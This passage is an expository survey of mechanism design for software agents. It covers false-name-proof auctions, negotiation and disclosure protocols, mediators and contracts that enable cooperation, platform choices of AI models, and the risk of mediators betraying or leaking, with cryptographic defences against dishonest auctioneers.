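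Other sellers must give up some efficiency. A seller could offer the two goods only as a bundle, with the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. Y's extra names would then be useless, and X would win for 8. But if two bidders each valued a different good at 7 and a third valued the pair at 12, the bundle would go to the third bidder, although selling the goods separately would create a value of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a false-name-proof auction called LDS that did better in simulations than always selling everything as one bundle. LDS still does not guarantee an efficient result.

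Unique identifiers for agents would stop a principal from posing as several bidders, provided that it could register only one. They would not prevent genuine bidders from colluding. Yokoo and colleagues describe two bidders who both want two goods, each slightly preferring a different one. If they bid honestly, each wins its favourite, which it values at 10, and pays 8. If each pretends to have no interest in the other's favourite, both pay nothing.

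### Protocols for dividing work

Agents sometimes have no money to exchange and must divide up work instead. Zlotkin and Rosenschein designed negotiation protocols for such agents in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996). They argued that game theory suits software well, because a programmer fixes an agent's strategy before the negotiation starts. Separate companies could agree on a public protocol and a recommended strategy, as long as none would gain by secretly building an agent that behaved differently.

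In one example, two agents are rearranging blocks. Each would need 8 moves to reach its goal alone, but together they can reach both goals in 8 moves. One agent has to make 2 of these and the other 6, so they toss a coin for the roles, and each expects to make 4 moves. Suppose the first agent claims to have an easier goal that it could reach alone in 2 moves. The protocol cannot assign it more than 2 moves, so the second agent has to make the other 6. The first agent still reaches its true goal, because the only arrangement of the blocks that satisfies both stated goals also satisfies its true goal.

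The lie works because one agent can achieve the other's hidden goal by accident. If the agents were delivering letters, an agent that hid a letter would have to deliver it itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say this is the main reason hiding tasks does not benefit an agent in many such domains. For the broader class of domains that includes the blocks, they could not find a mechanism that made agents report their goals honestly.

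They had more success when the goals were known and only their worth was private. A goal's worth is the most work an agent would do to reach it. Under their protocols, an agent that states a lower worth does less of the work. If both agents state a worth below the work they would need to do to reach their goals alone, the "strict" protocol ends the talks and the "tolerant" one lets them continue.

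Suppose again that each goal costs 8 moves alone and that both together cost 8. If each goal is worth 10 moves, both agents do best by claiming 8, and they share the work equally under either protocol. The result is stable and efficient even though neither agent has told the truth. But if each goal is worth only 6 moves, the strict protocol prevents a deal that would help both agents. The tolerant protocol would let them agree on 4 moves each, but an agent that expected the other to state 6 could claim a worth of 2 and leave the other with 6 moves. If both tried this, their stated worths would total less than the 8 moves needed, and they would have no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein think such lies are less likely in practice because an agent would need to know a lot about the other to risk one.

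### Disclosure on condition

All these mechanisms assume that an agent can state its private information but not prove it. A software agent might prove it by letting another agent inspect its code or records. That ability may not help much if the agent has to disclose first. If A proves that the hour is worth only 0.3 to it, B can offer 0.31 and take almost the entire gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies bargaining in which a party that learns the other's private information will offer the other only the least it would accept. The party with the private information can be worse off in some equilibria than if it could not disclose anything.

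In other situations, agents volunteer everything. The owner of the best used car proves its condition, and buyers conclude that cars without proof are worse. The owner of the next-best car then has a reason to prove its condition too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which unravelling fails. Two countries are close to war over some territory. The first offers the second a share of it without knowing whether the second's army is strong. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first could attack. So a strong country keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it offers too little, and the two countries go to war even though both would have preferred a settlement.

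The proposed remedy is conditional disclosure. Each agent submits a device that fixes in advance when the agent will disclose its information and how it will then act. The device could be a program that can examine the other agent's program. For the machine hour, each device could disclose its agent's true value only to a device that follows the same rule, and then trade at the midpoint if b is larger than s. It would refuse to trade with any other device.

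When s = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the agents trade at 0.55. An agent that submits a different device gets nothing, while taking part gives A an expected gain of (1 − s)²/4 and B an expected gain of b²/4. Neither can therefore gain by switching. They make every worthwhile trade and share the full average gain of 1/6 without a subsidy. In the same way, the second country could admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

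DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. With such devices, an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could expect if the others punished it while hiding their own information. An earlier theorem by Forges, for agents that can make conditional commitments but cannot prove anything, also required the payoffs to be incentive-compatible. Disclosure removes that requirement. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that an agent can claim any value and nobody can check. Here an agent can stay silent but cannot prove something false, so the mechanism no longer has to pay it for being honest. The other conditions, individual rationality and budget balance, still apply.

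The result does not determine which price the agents should choose. Their devices could equally well trade at a price a quarter of the way from s to b, and two devices built for different prices would not trade with each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that check one another's behavior instead of requiring an exact match in code. These programs still work when developers write the code differently, but not when the prices differ, and another program can exploit them slightly.

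An agent that shows its code for inspection may reveal its private information before the other side has shown anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the environment would delete its contents. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no existing AI system had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

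Even perfect inspection of an agent reveals only what the agent has been told. If A's principal values the hour at 0.3 but tells A that it is worth 0.5, A can honestly report 0.5 and prove that it believes this, and the price rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The principal then has the same reason to lie that the agent had. To prevent this, the proof would have to use evidence that the principal cannot easily invent, such as a signed offer from another buyer.

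## Third parties that recommend, act or enforce payments

Agents that cannot inspect one another can still use a third party. The weakest kind only recommends actions. A stronger kind acts for agents that delegate their decisions to it, and one that enforces payments can achieve even more. The theory of all three assumes that the third party follows its announced rules.

### Recommendations

In 1974, Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a lottery whose odds everyone knows, then privately tells each agent its own part. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best to follow its recommendation when the others follow theirs. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to A and b to B. For every recommendation a and every alternative a′, A must satisfy

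Σ_b p(a, b) · [u_A(a, b) − u_A(a′, b)] ≥ 0

where u_A is A's payoff and the sum runs over B's possible recommendations. B must satisfy the same condition for its own actions.

In the format game, the mediator can toss a fair coin and recommend either language to both agents or structured messages to both. Each agent knows that the other has received the same recommendation. If B obeys, A gets 5 by obeying a recommendation of language, 3 by obeying a recommendation of structured messages, and −2 by disobeying either. The same holds for B with the formats reversed, so neither agent gains by disobeying. Each agent's expected payoff is 4, as with the public coin toss described earlier.

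Secrecy adds nothing here, because each agent can infer the other's recommendation from its own. In other games, private recommendations achieve more. Suppose A and B share a server, and each can use it moderately or heavily:

| | B moderate | B heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **A moderate** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A heavy** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one agent chooses heavy use and the other moderate use, and a public coin toss between them gives each agent 4.5 on average. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses moderate use with probability 2/3 and expects about 4.67. A mediator can do better by choosing with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one agent is moderate, then telling each agent only its own recommended action. An agent told to choose moderate use thinks the other is equally likely to have been told either action, so it expects (6 +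 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from heavy use. An agent told to choose heavy use knows that the other was told to be moderate, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by switching. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5.

This works only if the recommendations stay secret. If A could see that the mediator had told both agents to be moderate, it would switch to heavy use. The mediator therefore needs a confidential channel to each agent, but it does not have to observe or control what they do. For a game that fits in a table, a computer can easily find a suitable lottery by linear programming, because the obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities.

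Recommendations cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent would disobey any recommendation to cooperate.

### Recommendations based on private reports

In a communication equilibrium, the agents report their private information to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator bases its recommendations on those reports. Each agent must do at least as well by telling the truth and obeying as by lying, disobeying or doing both.

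Suppose each agent in the format game has an urgent task on half of all days, independently of the other. On those days, matching on its favourite format is worth 20 instead of 5. If only one agent has an urgent task, the mediator would like to choose that agent's favourite; otherwise, it would like to toss a coin. But an agent with no urgent task would then average 3.5 by admitting it and 4.5 by claiming to have one.

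The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes making the agents fail. When both report urgent tasks, with probability 1/3 it tells both to use their own favourites, so they mismatch and lose 2 each. Otherwise it tosses a coin. A false claim of urgency now yields an average of 3.5, the same as the truth. If an agent has reported an urgent task and is told to use its favourite, the chance of a mismatch is one in five, so it still does best to obey. Over all days, each agent averages 8.5, compared with 7.75 if the mediator ignores the reports and always tosses a coin. The deliberate mismatches serve the same purpose as the refused trades in the truthful version of the double auction.

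A mediator can coordinate agents without running a lottery or sending private recommendations. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (1997) describes a procedure in which each agent sends the mediator a private message, and the mediator makes one public announcement, which depends only on those messages. Each agent works out what to do from the announcement and its own message. The procedure can reproduce any correlated or communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers, and no agent can gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

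### Acting for agents that delegate

A mediator can overcome the prisoner's dilemma if agents let it act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe the mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf but cannot stop them from playing directly. It announces in advance what it will do for every group of agents that might delegate to it. Each agent then decides whether to delegate or act for itself. If delegating is each agent's best choice when all the others delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) develops this concept further.

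In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating becomes a third action:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates or defects on its own, A gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting, and less from cooperating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore never worse than A's other actions and is sometimes better.

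Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If A is certain that B will defect rather than delegate, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch to delegating. If A has any doubt, it would delegate, because the mediator protects it if B defects and lets it share the gains if B delegates.

The mediator needs to know which agents have delegated, but not what the other agents are doing. It also needs exclusive control of the delegators' actions, because otherwise A could delegate, secretly defect and get 3 while the mediator cooperated on B's behalf. A software agent might give up control by handing the mediator its only access key.

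*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mediator can support in equilibrium any outcome that is better for every agent than some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The mediator carries out the better outcome if every agent delegates to it, and otherwise plays the delegators' parts of the Nash equilibrium. An agent that stays out alone then faces opponents who are playing that equilibrium, so it can get at most its equilibrium payoff.

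Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on a stricter requirement, that no group of agents can gain by leaving together. Few games have such equilibria without a mediator. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied how much information a mediator needs to meet this requirement, and found a class of mediators that can secure fair and efficient outcomes even when groups can leave. Navigation software is a natural application, since it can coordinate the drivers who follow its routes but has no power over anyone else.

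### Delegation without punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator's threat to defect doesn't hurt an agent that delegates alone, because defecting is that agent's best action anyway. In other games, carrying out a threat can hurt the agents that delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an app that reserves restaurant tables. If one customer refuses to let the app choose, a punishing mediator sends all the other customers to the same restaurant so that the one who refused probably won't get a table, but most of the others won't get one either. A customer who is unsure whether everyone will delegate would therefore be wise not to delegate.

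The Pareto mediator of McAleer and colleagues avoids such threats. Each agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates what every agent would get from the submitted actions. It then keeps the other agents' actions fixed and searches for actions for the delegators that maximise their total payoff without leaving any delegator worse off than under the submitted actions.

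In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can submit "defect" and delegate to the mediator. They would get 1 each, so the mediator replaces both actions with cooperation, which gives them 2 each. If A submits "cooperate" while B submits "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because every alternative would give B less than 3. So when both agents have submitted "defect" and delegated, neither can gain by changing its submission.

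The method can also settle the format game. Suppose A submits language, B submits structured messages, and both delegate. Their submissions would give them −2 each, so both would do better with either shared format. The two shared formats have the same total payoff, and if the mediator breaks ties with a fair coin, each agent expects 4. Each can safely submit its preferred format because the mediator prevents a mismatch. But if language were worth 6 to A, the mediator would always choose language because that maximises the total. Choosing what the mediator should maximise is the same problem as choosing a bargaining solution.

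With two agents, delegating an action to the Pareto mediator is never worse than taking it directly. If the other agent does not delegate, the outcome is the same. If both delegate, the mediator guarantees each at least the payoff from the actions they submitted. The mediator must know the agents' payoffs to keep this guarantee, and it must also see the actions of agents that do not delegate, so it needs more information than a mediator that only has to know who has delegated.

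McAleer and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete information by simulating customers at 300 Massachusetts restaurants, with predicted ratings based on Yelp reviews. When the ratings captured everything customers cared about, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a planner that assigned every table. When most of a customer's preferences were hidden from the platform, the mediator did much better than the planner, because customers could refuse the mediator's choices. In another test, two agents learned by trial and error to share a polluted river and an apple orchard. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and never learned to delegate to a mediator that punished.

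### Free riders

With more than two agents, the guarantee to delegators does not ensure that everyone delegates. Suppose three agents each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common fund. The contributions double, and all three share the total equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If two contribute, each of them gains 1/3 and the third gains 4/3. A lone contributor loses 1/3, so without a mediator nobody contributes.

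If all three submit "do not contribute" and delegate to the Pareto mediator, it has them all contribute, and each gains 1. But if one stays out, the mediator still has the other two contribute, because that leaves both better off. The one that stayed out then gains 4/3, so it has a reason not to delegate.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) analyses a mediator that deters this free riding by contributing less often when not all agents delegate. If only two of the three agents delegate, it contributes for them with probability 0.75. The third agent then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as from delegating. A higher probability would make staying out more profitable than delegating. A lower one would still bring all three agents in, but would waste more of the possible gains whenever one stayed out by mistake.

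Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators and agents together by trial and error, so a mediator had to learn such a rule. They imposed two conditions on the mediator's training. On average, an agent that delegates must get at least what it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must get no more than it would by delegating. In the three-agent game, the mediator learned to contribute for pairs with probability 0.774, close to the theoretical 0.75. On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone does, the agents scored 0.89, compared with 0.65 under a mediator that only maximised the delegators' total payoff. With 25 agents, the scores were 0.82 and 0.01.

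A mediator that maximises the total payoff can also drive away an agent it treats badly. In one of their games, both agents get 1 if they defect and 2 if they cooperate, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and leaves the second with 0. The mediator would always choose the sacrifice, so the second agent refuses to delegate. The best the mediator can do while keeping both agents is to choose cooperation half the time and the sacrifice the other half. The second agent then expects 1, the same as from mutual defection, and the first expects 3.5.

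The mediator can ask more of an agent that delegates for longer. Ivanov and colleagues describe a two-round game in which mutual defection always gives both agents 0. Mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 in the first round and 2 in the second. If the first agent can decide in each round whether to delegate, it will delegate only in the second. If it must decide once for both rounds, it delegates in both and gets −1 + 2 = 1. In training, it delegated in the first round about 1% of the time when it could decide in each round and 99% when it had to decide once.

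These experiments used small, purpose-built learning agents, and Ivanov and colleagues chose games whose best outcomes they already knew. The results show that an algorithm can learn a mediation rule that agents will accept, but they don't show that this would be easy in a complicated market.

### Enforcing payments

A third party that can move money between agents does not have to act for them. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 2. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

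| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

With the contract in force, each agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Because both agents cooperate, neither has to pay.

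The enforcer must be able to observe whether each agent cooperated and to collect payment from any that did not. Cooperation can be difficult to judge if, for example, an agent sends useless data, and no contract can anticipate every such case. Payments must also be worth something to the agent that receives them.

Where these conditions hold, contracts can achieve outcomes that mediators cannot. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, agent A can either do a job that brings agent B 10 and A nothing, or do something else that brings A 1 and B nothing. A mediator that can only choose actions cannot make the job worthwhile for A. If B commits to paying A 5 for the job, both get 5.

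### Why one-sided promises may fail

B's promise was enough in that example because only A had to do anything costly. Separate promises are less reliable when both agents have to be persuaded to cooperate. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied players who can make binding promises to pay one another depending on how they all act. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone knows everyone's payoffs and promises are free. Tewolde and colleagues read this work as showing that one-sided promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but whether they do depends on the payoffs.

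Suppose that a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3, and that each agent separately promises to pay the other 2 if it alone defects. Together, these promises have the same effect as the contract, and both agents would get 2 by cooperating. But A can instead promise to pay B slightly more than 1 for cooperating while A defects. B then prefers to cooperate, because it would get only 1 by defecting. A gets almost 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

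No other pair of promises solves this problem. Whatever B has promised to pay, A can promise to return it and then make the same offer, so A can always secure almost 2.5. B can do the same, but they cannot both get that much because their highest possible total is 4. If a lone defector gets only 3, as in the original game, A would get slightly less than 2 from its alternative promise, so it has no reason to abandon the original one. It would have a reason if the reward for defecting alone were even slightly larger.

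If the contract takes effect only when both agents accept it, A can no longer hold B to its promise while replacing its own. If A rejects the contract or insists on different terms, B is not bound either, and they return to mutual defection. A therefore accepts, because it gets 2 under the contract and 1 without it. This works whether a lone defector gets 3 or 3.5.

The agents may not both accept the contract. If B is sure to reject it, A gains nothing by accepting, so mutual rejection followed by mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The agents may also disagree about the terms. A contract could require B to pay A 0.9 when both cooperate, leaving A with 2.9 and B with 1.1. B would still do better than without a contract, so the agents have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

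Simpler promises can also help. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) found that people cooperated much more often when they could promise to pay their partners for cooperating, especially when the two payments were equal. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 10 and 13, and mutual defection gives them 7 and 6. If player 1 defects alone, the payoffs are 13 and 2. If player 2 defects alone, they are 2 and 15. Suppose player 1 promises 3 for player 2's cooperation, and player 2 promises 4 for player 1's. Each player then does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, and to defect if the other defects. The promises turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, like the stag hunt.

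An outsider with no stake in the game can make promises that avoid the weakness Jackson and Wilkie identified. Madmon and Tennenholtz show this with the format game. A platform promises A a bonus of 8 if A chooses language and B does not, and promises B the same bonus if B chooses language and A does not. If B chooses structured messages, A gets −2 + 8 = 6 from language and 3 from structured messages. If B chooses language, A already prefers language. The same reasoning applies to B, so both choose language and the platform pays nothing. The platform must still be able to pay, or the agents will have no reason to believe its promises. This scheme settles the dispute in A's favour, but the platform could favour B by attaching the bonuses to structured messages instead.

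### Choosing which agents to deploy

A third party can also intervene before the agents meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that principals choose the models, instructions and tools their agents will use, and that the best choice for one principal depends on what the others choose. The principals are therefore in a game with one another, which can end as badly as a prisoner's dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should work on this earlier game as well as the bargaining that follows.

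In one of their examples, two principals deploy agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. B's principal can also pay for a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation slightly more productive and gives B a larger share of the result. The payoffs after costs, with A's first, are:

| | A strong | A weak |
|---|---|---|
| **B strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
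| **B weak** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **B strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **B weak with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

A's principal does best with the weak model, and B's principal does best with the weak model and the tool, whatever the other does. They get 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would do better if they used strong models without the tool, but each would then gain by switching back.

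If the platform bans the tool, both principals still choose weak models, and the total payoff rises to 8.47. A's principal gains 0.72 but B's principal loses 0.05, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement. Madmon and Tennenholtz made up these payoffs to illustrate the argument, so the example does not show how often a ban would help.

Madmon and Tennenholtz's case study uses results from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models negotiate with one another in many simulated markets. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to make alternating offers on their behalf, with Alice's agent going first. The payoffs for choosing a pair of models are that pair's average payoffs in the benchmark. Without mediation, the game has one equilibrium, in which Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their payoffs total about 0.073.

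They then consider a platform that offers only Google's Gemini models and leaves out one outdated version, which raises the equilibrium total by about 11%. If the outdated version were available, the game would also have an equilibrium in which both principals chose it, and the total would be lower than with no restrictions. A platform that limited its catalogue without studying the resulting game could therefore lower the total.

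A second scheme keeps every model available and combines recommendations with payments. The platform draws a pair of models from a lottery, recommends one to each principal, and gives small vouchers for some pairs if both principals comply. Linear programming finds the best lottery and vouchers. The total rises to about 0.095, or 30% above the original equilibrium, and the vouchers cost about 0.007 on average. Subtracting that cost leaves an improvement of about 20%.

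No principals took part in the study, and the calculation treats the benchmark averages as exact payoffs. Principals with different markets in mind, or with newer models to choose from, would have different options or payoffs. The platform must also be able to check which models the principals have deployed. This is easier if it hosts the models, but it may then prefer the ones that earn it the most.

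Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets for AI agents may correct themselves as principals learn and adapt, while intervention could discourage useful experiments or cause new inefficiencies. They accept that mediation is sometimes harmful and call for research into when it is needed. But their price-tool game suggests that adaptation is not always enough, since learning more about the game would only lead the principals to its inefficient equilibrium faster.

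The other objection is that mediation can hurt some parties even when it raises the total payoff. It may also harm companies outside the game, such as the maker of a banned tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including these companies in the model and, where appropriate, requiring that mediation leave nobody worse off. The tool ban could meet that requirement for the two principals if A's principal paid B's at least 0.05 out of its gain of 0.72. The toolmaker would need compensation too.

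## How reliance on a trusted third party fails

A mediator that holds A's only access key can cooperate on A's behalf in the prisoner's dilemma while letting B defect. A mediator that favors neither agent can still do harm by cheating for its own profit, leaking what it learns, or faithfully enforcing a contract that omits something important.

### How much betrayal an agent can tolerate

Suppose both agents delegate, but A thinks there is a probability q that the mediator secretly works for B. If it does, A gets 0. If it doesn't, A gets 2. By defecting on its own, A would get 1, so delegating pays only while

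2(1 − q) ≥ 1

or q ≤ ½. A can tolerate this much risk because betrayal would cost it only 1 compared with acting alone, which is no more than it gains from honest mediation.

Suppose that betrayal leaves A with −10, perhaps because its data contains trade secrets. The condition becomes 2(1 − q) − 10q ≥ 1, so q can be at most 1/12. In general, if A gains g from honest mediation and loses c from betrayal, both compared with acting alone, it should delegate only if q ≤ g/(g + c).

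| A's payoff if betrayed | Loss compared with acting alone | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −10 | 11 | 1/12 |
| −100 | 101 | 1/102 |
| −1,000 | 1,001 | 1/1,002 |

Once the possible loss is much larger than the gain, multiplying the loss by ten divides the probability of betrayal that A can tolerate by about ten, so a good record soon stops being enough. A would need to see about 3,000 comparable cases without a betrayal to be 95% confident that a mediator meets the standard in the last row.

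Multiplying every payoff in the game by 1,000 leaves the threshold at ½, but it may raise q. B now gains 1,000 from a betrayal instead of 1, and can bribe the mediator with part of it. Suppose A would catch a bribed mediator half the time, and the mediator would then lose future business worth 500. Its expected loss is 250, so it would refuse a bribe of 1 but accept one of 300. A therefore can't infer much about how the mediator will behave in a large deal from its honesty in small ones.

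A can limit the damage by splitting the exchange into ten equal parts and leaving as soon as one goes wrong. In the game with a payoff of −10, a betrayal in the first part gives A a payoff of −1. A then defects in the other nine parts and gets 0.9, for a total of −0.1. With this split, A can accept any q up to about 0.48. This works only if A sees the result of each part before starting the next, and it doesn't help if the first part reveals the secret.

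Another defence is to require two mediators to approve every action. If each is corrupt with probability ¼, A should not rely on either alone when betrayal would give it a payoff of −10. If they are corrupt independently, the probability that both are corrupt is 1/16. That is within A's limit, as long as a corrupt mediator still does its job when the other is honest. But two copies of the same model, or two services with the same owner, would probably fail together.

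### An operator that invents bids

Some rules let the operator profit from lying even if nobody bribes it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6. An auctioneer that keeps the revenue can invent a bid of 9 and charge 9. The winner sees exactly what it would have seen if a real rival had bid 9.

The VCG mechanism for trading a machine hour has the same weakness. Each agent trades at the value the other reports, so if A values the hour at 0.3 and B values it at 0.8, an honest operator collects 0.3 from B, pays A 0.8, and loses 0.5. A dishonest operator can earn 0.48 by telling B that A reported 0.79 and telling A that B reported 0.31. Each agent still gains 0.01, and neither notices anything wrong unless they compare figures.

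Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, studied which auctions remain safe when the auctioneer can lie in any way that no single bidder would detect. They assumed that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, that only the winner pays, and that the bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. They considered only optimal auctions, which earn the seller the most revenue on average. Such auctions include a reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item. No optimal auction has all three of the properties in this table:

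| Auction, with the optimal reserve price | Needs only one round | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these is also the only optimal auction with its pair of properties. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer cannot raise the price by inventing a rival. But a bidder that values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, so it has to guess how much less to bid.

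In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose the auctioneer knows only that each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 12, which makes the optimal reserve price 6. When the second-to-last bidder drops out at 6, the auctioneer could pretend that this bidder is still in and let the price rise to 9. But the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anything between 6 and 12, so it would quit before 9 half the time. The bluff would earn 4.5 on average, while ending the auction honestly would earn 6 for certain. In the second-price auction, the auctioneer could safely charge 9 because it had already seen the bid of 10.

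The drawback of an ascending auction is that it may take many rounds. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, point out that auctions for online advertisements have to finish within milliseconds. Their alternative uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment reveals nothing about the bid inside, and the bidder cannot change the bid later. For bidders whose values come from the same distribution, the auction works as follows:

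1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to its bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to every bidder.
2. Each bidder opens its commitment, and the auctioneer forwards the opened bids.
3. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest, or the reserve price if that is higher.
4. Anyone who leaves a commitment unopened pays a fine to the winner.

Without the fine, the auctioneer could submit fake bids and decide later which to open. Suppose the only real bidder values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve price is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2 and opens it only if the real bid is also 2. It then earns 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. With a fine of 1, it earns 1 − 1 = 0 when it leaves the fake bid unopened, so its average falls to 1, the same as an honest auctioneer's.

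Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the reserve price is enough if the probability of very high values falls at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. With some heavier-tailed distributions, no fine is large enough. In their example, the probability that the bidder's value exceeds x is 1/x. An honest auctioneer earns 1 on average, but one that commits to ten enormous fake bids can earn at least 9.8. It rarely pays the fines, because the real bid is rarely high enough for the fake ones to matter.

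Later designs work in more cases. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) also uses commitments, and covers any distribution for which the best price to charge a single buyer is finite. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) lets each bidder send messages to everyone over a shared channel, so the auctioneer can no longer show each bidder a different set of commitments.

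In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) found that even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible if only the seller knows its cost, because the seller can gain by manipulating the timing or the reserve price during the auction. An ascending auction, however, can still be credible.

Two agents trading a machine hour can protect themselves more simply by agreeing in advance on a fixed price of ½ and having B pay A directly. The operator then has no figure to misreport and no money to keep. It can still block a trade by falsely telling one agent that the other refused, but it earns nothing by doing so. In exchange, the agents give up some of the gains from trade.

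### Leaks

A mediator can follow every rule and still harm an agent by passing on what it has learned. Suppose seller A and buyer B report their values, 0.3 and 0.8, in confidence and trade at the midpoint, so that each gains 0.25. If the mediator tells A that B reported 0.8, A can change its own report to 0.79. The price rises to 0.795, and B's gain falls to 0.005. A gains an extra 0.245 from the leak, so it would pay the mediator up to that amount for it.

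*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret price with his lawyer and asked the publisher to make an offer. If the offer was at least the secret price, the publisher would pay that price, and otherwise there would be no deal. The publisher therefore had no reason to understate the poem's value. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount, and Goethe would learn only that the publisher was willing to pay at least that much.

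Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with cryptography. The seller commits to a price without revealing it, and later proves that it applied that price. It writes the price as a string of zeros and ones, and disguises each digit as a power of one of two public numbers. The scheme uses enormous numbers, but a small example could use 2 and 3 as the public numbers. To commit to a 0, the seller picks a secret exponent, raises 2 to that power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. To commit to a 1, it does the same with 3.

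Suppose the buyer receives the number 13. It could stand for a 0, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13, or a 1, because 3⁵ = 243 also leaves 13. The buyer therefore learns nothing about the digit from the number. With numbers this small, the seller could find both exponents and later claim whichever digit it liked. With large enough numbers, cryptographers believe no existing computer can find both exponents in a reasonable time, so the seller cannot change its price.

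The buyer then states how much the item is worth to it. If that is less than the hidden price, the seller gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that the price is higher without revealing anything else about it. For more complicated mechanisms, the designer can also prove in advance that honest reporting is best for each participant and that nobody loses by taking part. Canetti and colleagues show that this is possible for any mechanism, and that a smartwatch could handle the computation in simple cases.

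But although the method hides the designer's information, participants still send their reports to the designer. In the machine example, A could commit to a hidden price of 0.55, and B would report 0.8. A can't use this report to raise the price of the current hour, but can use it to set the price of the next one. The proofs also cover only the properties the designer chooses to prove. Canetti and colleagues note that an employer could use their method to hire several workers without letting them compare the detailed terms of their contracts, which the workers might well want to do.

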